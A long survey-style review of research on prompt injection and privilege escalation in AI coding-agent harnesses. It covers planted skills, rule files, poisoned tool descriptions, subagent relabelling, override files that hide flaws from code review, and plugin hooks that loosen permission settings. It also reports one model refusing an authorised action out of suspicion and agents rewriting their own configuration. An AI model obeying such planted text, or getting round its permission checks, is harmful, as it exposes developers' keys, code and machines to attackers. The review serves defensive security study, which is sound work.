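Source-code studies can show that the design of a tested version permits escalation. Claude Code 2.1.88, for example, loads recent commit messages at the system rank whether or not anyone abuses this. The team ran every attack in a laboratory on planted material and collected no data from working developers, so the results can't show how often escalation happens in use.

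### How the routes arise

The paper's 16 attack vectors are general weaknesses that recur across harnesses. Seven concern where a harness looks for text, two concern the markup it puts around text, and seven concern its rules for choosing, combining or acting on the text it finds. Li and colleagues combined several of these vectors in five demonstrations.

Harnesses look for instruction files in more places than their users expect. Gemini CLI, for example, searches a project's subfolders. In one demonstration, a security-minded user checked the obvious folders before starting the agent but missed a file planted among what looked like build output. Its text led the agent to save an instruction to the user-wide memory, which Gemini CLI loads at the system rank. The user had turned on the sandbox, but the tool that saves memories still writes outside the project folder, so the instruction would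 remain even if the user deleted the repository.

Claude Code looks for skills near any file the agent opens, including files in an archive it has just downloaded, so a skill hidden in a website template became available without anyone installing it. A skill can also contain commands that the harness runs while loading the skill's text, and in the demonstration these commands gave the attacker control of the machine. The agent still had to choose to use the skill, and the paper does not report how often it would.

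A harness typically wraps a skill description in tags that mark where it begins and ends. This markup is weak protection because the tags are plain text that anyone can type. A publisher can put a closing tag partway through a description so that the rest appears to come from the harness.

In Cline, the same weakness affects the model's output, because the harness finds tool calls by parsing the text of the model's reply. In one demonstration, a maintainer told the agent that a bug report might contain planted instructions and asked it to print any it found instead of following them. The model did so, and Cline then parsed the printed text as a tool call and executed it. Training the model to resist injection would not have helped, because the model had already done what the maintainer asked.

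Some harnesses let one file replace another. Codex, for example, loads a certain override file instead of AGENTS.md if the project contains one. Li and colleagues set up an automated code review with Codex and submitted a pull request that contained a serious security flaw and an override file with instructions to skip the folder containing the flaw. Codex found nothing and approved the change. When the team submitted the same code without the override file, Codex reported the flaw. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because only one file differed.

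Text can also pass between two agents on the same machine. In the last demonstration, a commit message influenced how Claude Code formatted a source file, and the resulting comment matched a pattern that another agent, Aider, treats as a request from its user. Aider then loosened Claude Code's permission settings. When running in a mode that skips approvals, 10 of the 12 harnesses could rewrite their own configuration files, while Claude Code and Aider still asked first.

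### Responses from the vendors

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all 12 harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions meant to reduce the threats. Li and colleagues don't say which of the 16 weaknesses the new versions address, so developers can't assume that a current release fixes any particular one. The measurements describe specific versions of the harnesses. Claude Code is not open source, so the team worked from code that Anthropic had distributed in a debugging file in a public package.

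The paper's main recommendation is that vendors publish a context manifest listing every source a harness reads, with its role, its scope and the conditions under which it loads. Some software makers already publish similar lists of the components in their products. A manifest would not prevent any attack, but without one, a company can't tell what its developers' agents are reading. Li and colleagues had to build a research tool to discover facts that each vendor could have written down.

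### Relabelling when one agent instructs another

In the memory example, an attacker's text gained authority by passing through a file. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) found that such text can also gain authority without being stored in a file, when the harness starts a new conversation.

Coding agents often hand part of a job to a subagent, which works in a fresh context and reports back. The harness puts the task in a user message because that is where models normally receive requests. But the main agent wrote the task and may have copied its wording from a file in a stranger's repository, so the subagent can receive a stranger's text in the same role as a request from the developer.

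He and colleagues group all messages into three levels: tool, user and "system-effective", which covers anything ranked above an ordinary user message. They write *P*(*c*) for the level at which a piece of content *c* first enters the agent and *P*har(*c*) for the level the harness gives it later. Escalation occurs when *P*har(*c*) > *P*(*c*). This definition follows one piece of text through successive contexts, whereas Li and colleagues compare two sources.

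Delegation is one of several mechanisms that raise the level:

- A persistent goal is a task that the harness repeats to the agent, as a user message, until the work is finished. If planted text persuades the agent to set the goal, the attacker's words come back as the user's.
- A scheduled task does the same at a later time, which makes the cause harder to trace.
- A custom subagent has its own instructions, which the harness loads at the system-effective level. Text from a repository can end up in those instructions if the agent installs the subagent.

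In an early test in the paper, a repository contained a server program that plainly allowed anyone on the network to run commands, along with an instruction to start it. Codex, running GPT-5.5, read the code and refused to start the server. When the planted text led it to delegate the job, a subagent running the same model started the server at once.

He and colleagues attribute the difference to the message label. The label probably explains part of it, but the subagent also received a short task without the surrounding files, and it did not open the program before running it. The study did not test a fresh agent on the same short task labelled as tool output, which would separate the effect of the label from the effect of having less information.

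### Thirteen objectives on six harnesses

For the main experiment, He and colleagues asked each agent to set up a simple to-do application from a repository the attacker controlled. They defined 13 attack objectives, including stealing a service key, deleting a database, stopping a security monitor and gaining permanent access to the machine. They tested all six harnesses with unrestricted execution and repeated the tests on the three that offer automatic permission review.

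Delegation achieved all 13 objectives on every harness, with up to ten attempts allowed for each. For comparison, the team tried three existing techniques that leave the planted text at the tool level. One imitates the markup of a user message, which the models usually recognised as a trick. When the harness itself places a message in the user role, there is no imitated markup to recognise.

The table shows the results with unrestricted execution. The existing-techniques column gives the best of the three.

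| Harness and model | Objectives reached by existing techniques | Delegation: success per attempt | Delegation: success once relabelled | Custom subagent: success per attempt once installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | 96.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 100% | 65.0% |
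| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | 96.2% | 86.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | 96.2% | 86.7% |

The paper's headline success rate for delegation, 97.3%, is an average across nine combinations of harness and permission setting. It counts only attempts in which relabelling had already happened. Over all attempts, the average is about 65%. Testing seems to have stopped at the first success for each objective, so each combination has only 13 successful runs.

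The gap between the two averages comes from the step before relabelling. He and colleagues say their attack doesn't rely on prompt injection, but the main agent still has to read a stranger's file and act on its suggestion to delegate. Claude Code often declined to delegate. With unrestricted execution, the attack needed about three attempts per success, but it always worked once Claude Code had delegated. The suggestion to delegate looks innocent, so it gets through when a direct request to run harmful code does not.

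Attacks through custom subagents succeeded in an average of 80.3% of attempts, but this rate assumes the malicious subagent is already installed. Installation succeeded in 46% of trials on Claude Code and 77% to 100% on the other harnesses, so the average success rate for the complete attack is lower than 80.3%.

The 80.3% figure also applies only to a version of the attack in which the subagent's instructions pointed to a separate script containing the harmful code. When the instructions stated the harmful behaviour openly, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration. Claude Code refused every time, even though the instructions held the higher rank, while OpenCode carried out all 13 objectives. Higher rank therefore makes some models more likely to comply but doesn't guarantee that they will, and part of the 80.3% comes from hiding the harmful code.

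The team tested four routes through persistent goals and scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each route achieved all 13 objectives, but the paper doesn't report per-attempt success rates for these routes. Delegation also achieved all 13 on each of the three harnesses with automatic permission review, because the reviewer can mistake relabelled text for the user's own authorisation.

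### Loss of provenance

Both sets of escalations have the same cause, which He and colleagues identify as a loss of provenance. The harness carries text forward without a record of where it came from. If an agent writes a note from a web page and loads it a week later, nothing in the context links the note to that page. A subagent can likewise receive a task containing text from a repository file, with nothing to mark that text as a quotation.

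The trained ranking of roles can't correct for this relabelling and may make it worse. The better a model has learned to trust user messages over tool results, the more weight it will give to text relabelled as a user message. In the threat model of He and colleagues, every component works as its makers intended. The main agent delegates a clearly described step, the harness delivers it, and the subagent does what its user message says. If the harness kept an origin label on text as it moved, the model or a reviewer could at least see where the text came from.

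### Earlier flaws in the permission checks

A year before these studies, *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens after a planted instruction reaches the model. The researchers analysed eight widely used coding agents, four of them VS Code extensions and four built into their own editors or other applications. They recorded the traffic between each agent and its model, and read or reverse-engineered the agents' code where they could. The paper withholds the products' names because vendors were still working on fixes.

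All eight agents gave an attacker at least one way to add text to the model's input, and seven loaded a project's rule files without telling the user. Three included file and folder names in every request, so an instruction in a file's name could reach the model even if no one opened the file. Lee and colleagues then looked for faults in the tools the model could call. Three agents could read files outside the project without approval, and one of them could also write to such files. Several mishandled the checks that decide whether a command needs the user's approval.

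The team found 15 security issues. Each might seem minor alone, but by combining them, an outsider could use a web page or similar material to run arbitrary commands in five of the agents and steal files from anywhere on the machine in four.

Most of these issues are ordinary programming errors or overly broad permissions. They don't depend on text changing its role, and a vendor can fix them one at a time. When the paper appeared, two issues had been fixed and had entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A footnote mentions a patch for another, in which a diagram feature could leak data. Ten more were listed as "reported". Vendors classed some other findings as intended behaviour, arguing that the user triggers the attack by opening the material, but this assumes that a user who reads a web page has decided to trust it.

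The CVE list suggests, but does not confirm, that the two fixes were in the Cursor editor and the Roo Code agent. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in how Cursor checked commands against a list of permitted ones, fixed in version 1.3. The flaw matches an issue in the paper, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31699 · Cursor · Cursor* (2025) credits its discovery to an account name that resembles an author's email address. NVD's *CVE-2025-54377 Detail* describes a similar flaw in Roo Code, fixed in version 3.23.19, which matches the other issue. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54377* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates that record to July 2025. The public status of the ten "reported" issues is unclear.

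Similar flaws have kept appearing. In November 2025, after the Cursor fix, HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* listed another way around Cursor's list of permitted commands. Slides for the 2026 Black Hat talk *BadVibes* count 26 reports of command-injection flaws across 16 coding agents, including three in Cursor and two in Roo Code. Seven of the 26 had received a CVE number. A shell command's effect is hard to determine from its text because shells offer so many ways to write the same thing. In its response to HiddenLayer, Cursor's maker recommended running the agent in a sandbox.

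## Experiments on how often agents follow planted instructions

Getting text into an agent's context helps an attacker only if the agent acts on it. To measure how often agents do, researchers plant an instruction, give the agent an ordinary task and check whether it followed the instruction. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which it did. All the trials below assume that the attacker has already placed the text in a skill, a tool description or a repository, so the rates don't include the chance of failing at that step.

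### Skills with a malicious line in them

The most detailed test of skills is the benchmark that Schmotz and colleagues published in February 2026. They inserted malicious instructions into 23 skills, for work such as editing documents, training machine-learning models and handling payments. They then paired each injection with realistic tasks for the skill, which gave 202 injection-task pairs. Of these, 76 use obvious injections and 126 use contextual ones, such as the backup to a central server. Data theft is the largest category, followed by attempts to bias the agent's output and to install backdoors.

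The team ran Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI in isolated containers with models from late 2025 and earlier. After each run, a separate model acted as judge and inspected the agent's output, its files and a log of its shell commands. The attack counted as successful if the judge found evidence that the agent had executed the planted instruction. The judge also recorded whether the agent had finished the user's task.

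For contextual injections, the team ran each test with no policy, with a policy that permits the action, and with a policy that forbids it. The table shows how often each agent carried out the instruction. The last column is the rate under the permitting policy minus the rate under the forbidding one.

| Harness and model | No policy | Permitted | Forbidden | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
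| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% | 20.8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 29.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% | 27.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 15.1 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 6.4 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | −5.8 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 9.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% | 17.3 |
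| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% | 24.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 28.8 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 25.9 |

An agent that judged context perfectly would show a difference of 100 points, but the best result here is under 30. Most of these agents had a general tendency to comply or to refuse, and the policy shifted it only moderately.

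Claude Opus 4.5 was the exception, carrying out the permitted action in 1.4% of cases, less often than when the policy forbade it. Its explanations show that it noticed the policy and the skill mentioned the same unfamiliar server and concluded that an attacker had written both. This suspicion was sensible but wrong in this test, and a company that had authorised the backups would not have got them. Schmotz and colleagues tried several other ways of presenting the policy, but none reliably changed the result.

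With no policy, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 64.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 96.1% for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Its low attack success rates may therefore partly reflect a general difficulty completing tasks rather than resistance to attacks. Of the models in the table, GPT-5.2 under the forbidding policy comes closest to being both safe and useful, with 6.5% of attacks succeeding and 89.6% of tasks completed.

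The policy results are hard to compare across harnesses because the team put the policy into the system prompt in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, but into AGENTS.md in Codex, which loads that file at the lower user rank. The policies also differ in how specific they are. In the published example, the permitting policy names the exact server, while the forbidding policy prohibits transfers to "unapproved destinations" without listing the approved ones, so the agent has to infer that the skill's server is unapproved. A more explicit prohibition might have worked better.

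### Repeated attempts and the 80% headline

Obvious injections, which included deleting the user's files and sending phishing emails to every contact, need no policy because the agent should always refuse them. The table gives the success rate for one attempt, followed by the share of injections that worked at least once in five attempts. In one version of the five-attempt test, the team moved the injection to five places in the same skill file. In the other, they varied the skill, the position and the user's task together.

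| Model | One attempt | Five positions | Five attempts, everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% | 19.4% |

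(The columns use different subsets of injections and different judges, so small differences between them mean little.)

Repeating an attack helps the attacker, but much less than it would if the attempts were independent. At 46.3% per attempt, five independent attempts on Sonnet 4.5 would succeed at least once in about 96% of cases, but the observed figure was 66.7%. For Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 58%, but the observed figure was 19.4%. This is probably because a model almost always refuses some injections and almost always accepts others. An attacker facing Opus 4.5 would therefore gain more from finding an injection it accepts than from repeating one it refuses. Changing only the user's task made no statistically significant difference, but moving the injection within the file changed the result.

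The paper's abstract reports an attack success rate of up to 80% with frontier models, but Schmotz and colleagues don't tie this figure to a particular result. The highest single-attempt rates in their tables are 68.3% for obvious injections and 67.6% for contextual injections without a policy. The running text, however, gives Gemini 3 Flash 79.0% where the table has 67.6%, and Haiku 4.5 41.0% where the table has 8.6%. The percentages in the table all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 139, which one caption gives as the number of contextual cases. The 79.0% figure does not, so it probably comes from a different run or an earlier version of the benchmark. Five varied attempts on Gemini 3 Flash reached 83.3%, which is also close to 80%, but this is not a single-attempt rate.

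The 80% figure is either a single-attempt rate that doesn't match the detailed table or a rounded result for repeated attempts. Either way, it describes the most vulnerable model. In the same tables, several models follow fewer than a third of the injections on a single attempt.

Schmotz and colleagues also tested what an attacker gains from controlling more of the skill. Putting the harmful code in a separate script raised the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual injections and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones, often because the model ran the script without reading it. Adding a malicious sentence to the skill's description, which is loaded into every session, raised the average success rate for three models from 46.8% to 64.5% with no policy and from 26.1% to 43.7% with the forbidding policy. This suggests that descriptions deserve particular scrutiny, but the added sentence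 also repeated the attacker's instruction, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the description's position from the effect of repetition.

The results may not carry over directly to programming. In a breakdown by skill, the paper lists a maximum success rate of 0% for skills on code review, unit tests and database migration, and about 45% for those on Word documents and presentations. Different skills received different injections, which could account for the gap. (It is also unclear how these maxima were calculated, since some models exceed 45% overall.)

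### Attackers who revise a failed skill

Attackers can test a skill on their own copy of an agent and rewrite it until the attack works. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *SkillJect*. Their system plants a script in a genuine skill, has an agent use the skill for a task, and revises the skill's instructions if the agent doesn't run the script. They tested it on 100 skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, with four kinds of harmful script. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the script, even if the script did no damage.

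| Model in Claude Code | Skills tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 100 | 97.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 100 | 94.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 83.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 30 | 95.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30 | 92.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 30 | 90.2% |
| MiMo-V2.7 | 30 | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 28.7% |

Using OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, as the harness barely changed the results for the four models that the team tested on all 100 skills. The rates in OpenClaw were 97% for GLM-4.7 and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In this experiment, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness.

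These rates assume the attacker has already tested the attack on the same model and task. Without the revisions, the rate on GLM-4.7 falls from 97.2% to 80.5%. When Jia and colleagues tried skills prepared against GLM-4.7 unchanged on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 35.8% worked. They also tested each poisoned skill, unchanged, on 20 other tasks with GLM-4.7, such as asking a weather skill about a different day, and the average success rate dropped to about 75%. A publisher who doesn't know what users will ask for, or which model they use, should expect rates closer to these lower figures.

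As a comparison, the team wrote the malicious commands into the skill text without disguising them, and no model ran them in either harness. They also collected malicious skills that others had published online and tried them on four agents. Only a small fraction had their intended effect, and the agents ignored or refused the rest. Many real attacks may therefore be much less effective than the ones researchers build.

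The 0% is compatible with the earlier benchmark, where obvious injections succeeded 46.3% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because those injections are obvious only in what they do. Their wording resembles a normal maintenance procedure, so a model that checks for hostile language would find little. Jia and colleagues reran a set of them on newer models and measured a 26.7% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Automatically revising the instructions, while keeping the same skills and scripts, raised the rate to 48.9%.

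### Tool metadata

An attacker can publish a tool with a description that makes it sound more suitable than its rivals, or with a name that closely resembles that of a trusted tool (which Maloyan and Namiot call tool squatting). The model may then choose the attacker's tool. The agent still does the job the user asked for, but the attacker receives whatever data the agent sends to the tool and controls the answer that comes back. This manipulation only works if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

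Tool poisoning can work without the attacker's tool ever running. The tool's description contains a command unrelated to its function, for example that the agent must read a private key before any file operation. The model reads the description when the tool is registered, and it can then carry out the command with a trusted file-reading tool that the user installed. An approval prompt for calls to unfamiliar tools could therefore stop a tool that merely attracts too many calls, but would miss the poisoned description.

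*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured tool poisoning with 1,348 test cases based on 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. Each test placed one poisoned description in the system prompt beside a server's genuine tools, gave the model an everyday request and recorded the model's tool calls. An attack succeeded if the model called a genuine tool to perform the malicious action. The models ran in a plain MCP set-up, not in a coding agent, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

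The average attack success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 were close behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the average, at 34.3%, and a version of Qwen3 had the lowest rate, at 5.1%.

Commands that altered one detail of something the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.7% for commands that told the model to perform an extra action in the background. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed detail is harder to notice because the model still calls the same tool it would have called anyway.

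Several of the Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written reasoning stage, so the effect of reasoning can be measured within the same model. Reasoning made all of them more vulnerable, and the 32-billion-parameter version's rate rose from 23.7% to 58.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible because they follow instructions better. The evidence that reasoning increases susceptibility is good, but the evidence that general capability does is weaker. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a lower rate than the 8-billion one, and in later tests by Jia and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rates.

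Models rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. In most failed attacks, the model just did what the user had asked. The user is just as safe, but a model that overlooks one planted instruction may not recognise a better-written one. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model called the attacker's tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because the action would not be stealthy, although the attack had clearly influenced the model.

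They also took malicious instructions that an existing benchmark plants in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. On the one small model they tried, the instructions succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. A bare command in a tool result is the newest text in the context, whereas in a description it is one line among many, with no indication of when it applies. Results from one entry point may therefore be very weak evidence about another.

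### Repository files in 2025

The best-known figures for files in a repository come from AIShellJack, a test system that Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) described in *Your AI, My Shell*. They put 314 malicious instructions into coding-rule files, which developers often download to tell an assistant how to write code in a given language. The instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The team tested the Cursor editor and GitHub Copilot on real codebases, with settings that let the assistants run any command without approval, and ran each test once.

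| Assistant and model | Project | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | Five projects | 66.9% to 84.1% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | One TypeScript project | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | One TypeScript project | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | One TypeScript project | 41.1% |

People often cite this result as a range of 41% to 84%. The 84% is for Cursor on its most vulnerable project, and the 41% is for Copilot with one model on a single project. The same Claude model was more vulnerable in Cursor than in Copilot, so the harness made a difference at that time.

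Liu and colleagues used a generous definition of success, counting a run if the assistant's commands overlapped sufficiently with the expected ones, even if the attack didn't finish. They checked 339 results by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. If the same share applied to the highest success rate, 84.1%, the rate of fully completed attacks would be about 75%. Some of the intended actions were also fairly mild, such as listing the machine's environment variables, which can expose secrets but which programmers also do for ordinary reasons. Discovery techniques of this kind succeeded 91.1% of the time on average, compared with 55.6% for sending data out.

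The results are now dated. They describe mid-2025 versions of two products, with the approval prompts turned off. The 2026 article by Liu and colleagues repeats the 41% and 84% figures and reports no new trials.

### The user's task and wording

AIShellJack's standard request was to refactor the codebase according to the rules file. In a small follow-up with 20 of the attacks, Liu and colleagues tried four other requests, including one to rewrite the project's README and several that didn't mention the rules file. With each request, between 15 and 19 of the 20 attacks worked, and they concluded that the developer's request matters little. Changing the attacker's wording had a far larger effect, with between 0 and 19 of the 20 attacks working.

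Zhu, Zhao and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a newer experiment, *Beyond the Payload*. They poisoned 20 real repositories and ran Codex 1,920 times with a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, varying the task, the style of the request and the skills and rules supplied to the agent. They counted an attack as successful only if a secret they had hidden on the machine arrived at a test server.

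| Task | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1% to 50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2% to 28.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.2% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 6.4% to 11.5% |

An agent asked to run the tests leaked the secret about five times as often as one asked to fix a bug, and it rarely warned the user. Zhu and colleagues think agents treat test files as part of the project's infrastructure rather than as something to inspect.

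For every task except installation, the planted material was in a test file, either as malicious code or as a call to malicious code elsewhere in the repository. Running the tests can execute that code without the model reading or obeying anything. The 45.5% therefore combines prompt injection with the older risk of running untrusted code. It is still a realistic measure of the risk to someone who gives an agent this job, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 follows 45.5% of planted instructions.

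The location of the planted text helps reconcile the two experiments. A rules file applies to the whole project, and Cursor found it even when the request didn't mention it, so changing the request made little difference. A test file matters only if the agent opens or runs it, which depends on the task. Skills seem to lie in between. The task affects whether an agent loads a skill, and Jia and colleagues found that the task still had some influence afterwards.

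Zhu and colleagues also looked at how people phrase the same task. They collected screenshots of real requests from social media, extracted 635 usable prompts and grouped them into 15 styles. After a preliminary test, they kept the three styles whose results differed most from those of a plain request, by between −10.6 and +7.3 percentage points. One style was chatty and vague, one was very short and indirect, and one was full of typing errors.

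In the main experiment, very short requests reduced the attack success rate, apparently because the agent did less work and so never reached the malicious code. This is of little benefit to developers, since the agent may not have finished the task either. The agent tended to warn users less often when requests were full of errors, but Zhu and colleagues describe this only as a trend. They deliberately chose the most distinctive styles, so the effect is probably smaller for most developers. The task requested appears to matter considerably more than the politeness or care of the wording.

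### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to combine these studies into one overall success rate, but the result would have no clear meaning.

| Study | Planted text | Newest models tested | What counted as success | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmotz and colleagues | A skill with fixed wording | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | A judge found that the agent had acted on the instruction | 8.5% to 68.3%, one attempt, no policy |
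| Jia and colleagues | A skill revised after failures | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | The planted script ran | 28.7% to 97.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | A tool description | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The model issued the malicious call | 5.1% to 72.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | A coding-rule file | Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A sufficiently similar command ran | 41.1% to 84.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | A test or configuration file | GPT-5.4 | The secret reached a test server | 8.6% to 45.5%, by task |

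The criteria in the fourth column apply to different stages of an attack, so the same run could count as a success in one study and a failure in another. For example, a model may issue a call that the harness blocks, or a script may run but have no network connection.

Permissions differ as well. Liu and colleagues gave their assistants blanket approval in advance, so their rates apply to developers who do the same. The rates might be lower for developers who review each command, depending on how carefully they read. But removing an assistant's terminal access doesn't rule out the attack, because harmful commands can also end up in project files that the developer later runs.

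Attack success rates can vary widely with the attacker's effort alone. Jia and colleagues report that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, succeeded 0% of the time with undisguised commands, 26.7% with injections written by people, and 48.9% when software had revised the instructions around the same scripts. An average of these rates would not represent any one kind of attack.

A pooled figure would also depend heavily on which team ran the most tests. Wang and colleagues tested 1,348 cases on 20 model settings, which produces about 27,000 results, compared with 1,920 for Zhu and colleagues. The average would therefore mostly describe older models that weren't working as coding agents.

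Nor do any of these rates give the chance that a particular developer will come to harm. Roughly, that chance for one session is:

*P*(harm) = *P*(the agent reads the text) × *P*(it acts, having read it) × *P*(nothing stops the action)

The experiments mostly estimate how often an agent follows a planted instruction once the instruction has loaded. As an invented example, suppose a developer has installed a malicious skill that loads in one session out of ten, the agent follows its instruction 30% of the time, and the sandbox or an approval prompt stops half of those actions. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5% per session, and it is zero for a developer who never installs the skill. A 30% success rate can therefore correspond to a much lower risk per session.

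Comparisons within a study are much more reliable because the researchers hold most conditions constant. For example, the finding that a malicious description adds to the effect of a malicious skill doesn't depend on whether the starting rate is typical of agents.

In their January 2026 review, Maloyan and Namiot misreport the results for AIShellJack. They took their success rates from other studies and ran no experiments to check them. They report that AIShellJack succeeded most often at stealing data, at 84%, and least often at gaining lasting access, at 41%. In the original paper, data theft succeeded less often than gaining lasting access, with averages of 55.6% and 62.7% respectively. The 84% and 41% are the highest and lowest rates across projects, editors and models, not rates for different attacker goals.

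The review's figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract lists 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but its list of contributions gives 31 and 12. The abstract also reports success rates above 85% when attackers adapt to a defence, but two of the six rates in the review's table of adaptive attacks are 78% and 82%. Its classification of attacks by how they arrive, what form they take and how they spread is still useful, but the original experiments are a better source for success rates.

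## Demonstrated attacks through plugins, marketplaces and tool descriptions

Researchers who measure attack success rates run many trials on material they have prepared. Security companies more often build one complete attack against a product that developers already use, and publish how it worked. Such a demonstration proves that the attack was possible on a particular version of the product, but it can't show how often the attack would succeed or whether anyone has used it on real developers.

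Most researchers who publish these demonstrations also sell security products, so they have a reason to describe a flaw as broad, new or urgent. Their technical findings can still be sound. The best confirmation is when the vendor changes the affected product, which happened after some of these attacks but not others.

### A poisoned tool description in Cursor

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) coined the term "tool poisoning". In its demonstration, the attacker controls an MCP server that offers a tool for adding two numbers. For the attack to work, the developer has to connect the server to the Cursor editor, ask for a sum and approve the tool call.

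The tool's description contained instructions unrelated to addition. The model followed them and opened Cursor's MCP configuration file, which often holds login details for other servers, and the developer's private SSH key, which gives access to other machines. It then passed the contents to the tool through a spare text parameter. The description also instructed the model not to mention the files and to talk about arithmetic instead.

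Cursor asked for approval before the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input. The developer saw a request to run a tool that adds numbers, and approved it. Cursor also showed users only a simplified version of the tool, while the model received the whole description.

In a second experiment, Invariant connected two servers to Cursor. One was trustworthy and could send email. The other offered the adding tool again, this time with false instructions in its description about how to address emails. When the developer asked the agent to email a named person, the agent sent the email to the attacker instead, using the trustworthy server's email tool, which worked as its publisher intended. The malicious server only had to be connected; the developer did not have to use its tool.

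Invariant also pointed out that a server can change its descriptions after the developer has approved the server, which the company called a "rug pull". It recommended that harnesses show users the full descriptions and check them against a stored hash. Ten days later, in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), the company launched a scanner for poisoned descriptions and rug pulls.

Invariant listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier among the providers it considered susceptible, but ran both experiments on Cursor. It inferred the broader risk from a shared design, in which the harness passes descriptions to the model without checking or displaying them. Tests that Wang and colleagues ran later that year supported this inference fairly well, since poisoned descriptions worked on many models. Invariant reports no response from Cursor's maker, and its results apply to the editor as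 it was in early 2025.

### A Claude Code plugin that sent away source code

An MCP server mainly lets an attacker put text in front of the model. A plugin can also contain code that the harness runs automatically. PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for its customers, combined injected text with such code in *Hijacking Claude Code via Injected Marketplace Plugins*. The work is undated, but it describes plugin marketplaces as a new feature, and Red Hat cited it in August 2026.

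The attacker controls a marketplace and a plugin, both of which anyone can publish on GitHub for free. The developer has to add the marketplace, install the plugin and use one of its commands, which are shortcuts that insert a prepared prompt. According to Anthropic, adding a marketplace and installing a plugin take one typed command each, plus a confirmation screen where the developer chooses the installation scope.

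PromptArmor's plugin offered help with debugging. Its prompt instructed the model to consult a documentation service, which was actually the attacker's server, and to send it any code that would help explain the problem. The plugin also contained a hook that loosened Claude Code's permission settings, so the harness no longer asked the developer before running the type of command that uploads data.

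| Step | What carried it out |
|---|---|
| Loosening the permission settings | Ordinary code in the plugin's hook |
| Searching the project for relevant code | The model, persuaded by the planted prompt |
| Issuing the command to upload the code | The model, persuaded by the planted prompt |
| Running the command without asking | The harness, following the altered settings |

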